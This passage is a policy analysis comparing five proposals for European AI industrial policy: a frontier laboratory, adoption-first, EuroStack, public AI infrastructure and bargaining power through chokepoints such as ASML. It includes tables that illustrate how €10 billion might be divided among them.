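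Snabe, the Commission's envoy, wants to move industrial AI from research to implementation in months instead of years, according to The News International. The blueprint contains ten initiatives with a horizon of 2030 and specific steps for the next 12 months, Kostaki (2026) of the Cyprus News Agency reported. It calls for simpler rules, faster certification and more investment, and gives Europe 12 to 18 months to catch up, according to Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026). (Such deadlines are common. In 2024 Juijn and colleagues thought that the following months could make or break their own project.)

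Two of those three requests would cost the taxpayer little. A machine-tool maker that has a working AI safety feature and is waiting for an inspector will gain more from a faster inspection than from a grant. Adoption could therefore be the cheapest of the five aims, but only if slow procedures are what holds firms back. Reports of the blueprint give no total cost. By implication, the blueprint would put less money into frontier training. The employers' federations are less willing to choose between aims, since they also ask for sovereign computing capacity and cloud services.

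The main objection is that Europe would depend on foreign suppliers. Without European systems to apply, Tarkowski wrote for Open Future, Europe would serve as a sales representative for the largest AI companies. Snabe answers that the region with the most powerful AI will not necessarily win. The proposal assumes that several suppliers will keep selling good models at falling prices, and American limits on foreign access would weaken that assumption. Open-weight models offer some protection, because a developer cannot take back a model that a firm has already downloaded. But if Chinese developers stopped publishing new ones, the firm's model would slowly become outdated.

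Supporters of the frontier laboratory also reply that adoption depends on it. The blueprint for a CERN for AI attributes firms' hesitation to a lack of trusted European systems, and cites a Deloitte finding that organisations that see AI results as reliable are 24% more likely to adopt AI. The causation could easily run the other way, with people coming to trust tools they already use. Many Danish firms also already use AI without any such European system, so the lack of one cannot be the main obstacle everywhere.

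### A European stack

EuroStack is a proposal for Europe to run its digital economy on technology that Europeans control at every layer, from chips to cloud services and software. The economist Francesca Bria set out the idea in a chapter of the AI Now Institute's *Redirecting Europe's AI Industrial Policy* (2024). In a 2025 report for the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, Bria and two co-authors estimated that it would cost about €300 billion over ten years and proposed starting with a €10 billion European technology fund.

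The argument for covering every layer is that independence at only one is worth little. A European model that runs only in an American cloud is exposed to American law, and a European chip will not survive unless European data centre operators buy it. Each supplier is waiting for a customer at the next layer, so someone has to coordinate them. Companies that support EuroStack want governments to do this mainly by buying European products, which would give suppliers orders instead of grants. These purchases would replace routine public spending on American cloud services.

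Open Future rates Europe's dependence as high for chips, medium to high for system software, cloud services and models, and medium for data. Europe could start where it is most dependent, which is chips, or where it could replace a foreign supplier soonest, which is probably cloud services. Both rules are sensible but give nearly opposite answers, and the €300 billion total doesn't settle which to follow.

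Opponents object to the cost. The Chamber of Progress, an American lobby group backed by Amazon and Google, put the price of replacing foreign technology at more than €5 trillion, about 17 times Bria's figure. EuroStack's supporters answer that they don't want to copy all of that technology. They would connect existing European suppliers through common standards and stay open to foreign technology. This is a fair reply to the €5 trillion estimate, but it makes the plan more like Gaia-X, which had common standards but too few customers. The main difference from Gaia-X would be guaranteed public orders.

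A ten-year plan also depends on the technology changing slowly enough to be worth rebuilding. That is plausible for data storage and office software but much less so for AI chips, so EuroStack makes more sense as cloud policy than as AI policy.

### AI as public infrastructure

Tarkowski argues that the Commission should first ask what public value Europe needs to create, and only then which digital tools would create it. On this view, Europe should aim for open AI systems under public control that meet needs people have identified. Every hospital and start-up can use a taxpayer-funded open model without a licence fee, and outsiders can inspect it. Tarkowski also expects gains in security and cultural diversity.

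Tarkowski would direct money first to open models and to two or three sectors, instead of the Commission's eleven or fourteen. As an example of the present approach, Open Future describes €221.8 million that the Commission spread over fifteen calls, an average of €14.8 million each, on subjects from quantum photonics to virtual worlds. Tarkowski also wants officials to identify cases where AI is the wrong tool, which is not an aim of any of the other four proposals.

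The AI Now Institute wants officials to test the claim that AI raises productivity before they spend money on it, to attach labour and climate conditions to any funding, and to keep public money away from companies that already dominate the market. It also warns that large-scale AI may be incompatible with Europe's climate goals. Tarkowski, by contrast, welcomes open frontier models. People who all call for AI in the "public interest" could therefore vote on opposite sides when a gigafactory needs planning permission. Neither the institute nor Tarkowski gives a total cost.

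Of the five proposals, this one fits recent events least well. Tarkowski assumed in 2025 that AI would develop slowly and affect the economy gradually. The assumption of slow development now looks wrong. The assumption of gradual economic impact has held up better, since most European firms did not yet use AI in 2025, so public bodies may still have time to choose carefully.

A possible objection to public models is that Chinese companies already give away better open models, which a city could run on a European computer for the cost of electricity and staff. Tarkowski answers that public infrastructure needs democratic control over how a model develops, as well as permission to use it. That is a good reason to maintain European skills and data for smaller languages, but a weaker one to pay for a complete frontier model. Tarkowski also admits that public models will take time and that public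 bodies may sign up with commercial suppliers in the meantime. Rules that let public bodies such as hospitals switch suppliers would help now, whatever Europe builds later.

### Bargaining power

The last group wants to ensure that the United States or China would lose too much by cutting Europe off from AI. Neither Europe nor anyone else can become self-sufficient soon, and other countries are less likely to bully a supplier they need. The Tony Blair Institute's *Europe in the age of AI* calls this treating sovereignty as "leverage, not autarky".

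Europe's strongest source of leverage is ASML, the only company that makes the machines for printing the most advanced chips. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner* that in September 2026 the Nobel-winning economist Philippe Aghion, the former EU competition commissioner Margrethe Vestager and others proposed that an alliance of willing member states use ASML's position and similar chokepoints. They also called for Europe to have 15% of the world's AI computing capacity by 2030. Two months later, reporters were describing the 15% figure as an EU goal.

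*Back to the future*, a 2025 paper from the European Council on Foreign Relations, describes a possible bargain in which the EU would keep restricting sales of lithography machines to China, as Washington wants, in return for an uninterrupted supply of AI chips. The International Center for Future Generations' *AI preparedness* suggests preparing by mapping who depends on whom in the chip industry, investing where that strengthens Europe's position, and building a high-security data centre.

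The obvious danger is retaliation. ASML's most advanced machines contain a light source made in San Diego, and the Dutch government issues the export licences, so the Commission can't use these exports as leverage on its own. ECFR proposes offering a trade instead of making a threat. But the Netherlands already restricts these sales, and Washington already benefits. Europe would gain leverage only if the Americans believed it might lift the restrictions, which would help a rival that many European governments also fear.

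Most of this proposal would cost little, apart from the 15% target, for which Stanciuc gives no cost estimate. It depends on AI soon becoming powerful enough for governments to ration access to it, and on chipmakers continuing to need ASML. If progress is slower, Europe will have wasted some diplomatic effort and a modest sum on mapping supply chains. The proposal is therefore a fairly inexpensive hedge, but not a complete AI policy.

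### The four questions again

All five proposals describe a change in the world, which answers the first of the four questions to ask of any programme. Their answers to the other three are less detailed.

| Proposal | For whom first? | What measure and date? | What gives way? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier laboratory | Researchers, then firms and governments | Computing to match the leaders by 2026; no overall measure of trustworthiness | Computers spread across many countries |
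| Adoption first | Industrial firms | Faster adoption by 2030, with no public figure | By implication, frontier training |
| EuroStack | European suppliers | €300 billion over ten years, which measures spending | Purchases from American cloud companies |
| Public infrastructure | Public bodies and the people they serve | None | Long lists of sectors, and AI projects without a proven need |
| Bargaining power | Governments and users of foreign AI | 15% of world AI computing by 2030 | Some freedom to export chipmaking equipment |

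Critics of the Commission's vagueness have mostly not specified what would count as failure for their own plans. But they are clearer than the Commission about what Europe should give up, perhaps because they do not need 27 governments to agree.

### The same €10 billion, five ways

The table shows how each group might spend the €10 billion of public money planned for the gigafactories if it could decide, in billions of euros. The first column of figures scales down the budget of Juijn and colleagues. The other four are illustrations, because the other groups have not published a comparable breakdown.

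| Spending | Frontier laboratory | Adoption first | EuroStack | Public infrastructure | Bargaining power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing, buildings and energy | 8.6 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Researchers and models | 1.4 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Help for firms and public bodies to use AI | 0 | 6.5 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 0 |
| European makers of chips, equipment, cloud services and software | 0 | 0 | 6.0 | 0.5 | 5.0 |
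| Data, testing and security | 0 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

For the frontier laboratory, €10 billion would cover 32% of the full budget and buy about 63,500 superchips, enough for roughly one and a half of the proposed campuses. The proposal warns that half-measures may earn back less than they cost, because customers mostly choose the best model. A third of the money could therefore produce much less than a third of the benefit.

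Under adoption first, the government might spend €5 billion of the €6.5 billion on grants of €50,000 each:

€5 billion ÷ €50,000 = 100,000 firms

The EU has about 1.5 million firms with at least ten employees, so this would raise adoption by at most 6.7 percentage points, about as much as it rose between 2024 and 2025. If half the recipients would have bought AI anyway, the effect falls to 3.3 points. Grants alone cannot get Europe to 75%, which strengthens Snabe's case for working on rules and certification.

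EuroStack's €6 billion would go further as a subsidy for buyers than as grants to factories. If European services cost 20% more than American ones, it would cover the difference on purchases that would otherwise have cost:

€6 billion ÷ 0.2 = €30 billion

If the aim is public infrastructure, the number of sectors supported matters more than the total budget. The €3 billion for helping users would give three sectors €1 billion each, but fourteen sectors only €214 million each. If the aim is bargaining power, €5 billion would probably make more difference to ASML's smaller suppliers than to ASML itself, which spends over €4 billion a year on research.

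The actual gigafactory programme is closest to the first column, minus the researchers, although the finished products in its first order belong with adoption.

### Which proposals fit together

The proposal to build bargaining power is the easiest to combine with the others, because it relies mainly on export licences and treaties. An alliance could also grow out of a shared laboratory, since the blueprint for a CERN for AI would admit Britain, Canada and Switzerland as founding members. EuroStack is the exception, because the United States is unlikely to guarantee Europe's chip supply while European governments stop buying American cloud services.

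One budget can fund both adoption and public infrastructure if both concentrate on the same few sectors. For example, a programme to help hospitals use AI could pay for open tools and the staff to run them. Adoption is harder to reconcile with EuroStack, because a hospital that needs a system this year may have to choose between the best product and a European one.

A frontier laboratory could supply the open models that Tarkowski wants, but its designers also expect to earn money from licensing closed models and to keep some security research secret. Governments would have to decide what the laboratory releases openly before the first large training run. The laboratory and the public services would also compete for the same chips.

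Electricity is another constraint, because the full version of the laboratory needs 470 megawatts for its computing equipment, half the combined minimum for all seven gigafactories. Staff may be even scarcer, since EFAI, Mistral and SPRIND's ten teams will all try to hire the few people in Europe who have trained very large models. Adoption mostly needs different people, such as engineers who know both a production line and the software, so it competes with a laboratory more for money than for staff.

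A government with €10 billion could afford €1 billion for a laboratory of EFAI's size, the €6.5 billion to help users and the €1.5 billion for security and mapping supply chains. The remaining €1 billion would not cover the 200,000 superchips or EuroStack. This mix would suit Europe well if last year's models remain good enough for most work and stay on sale, but would leave it very vulnerable if the newest models became essential and their owners stopped selling them abroad.
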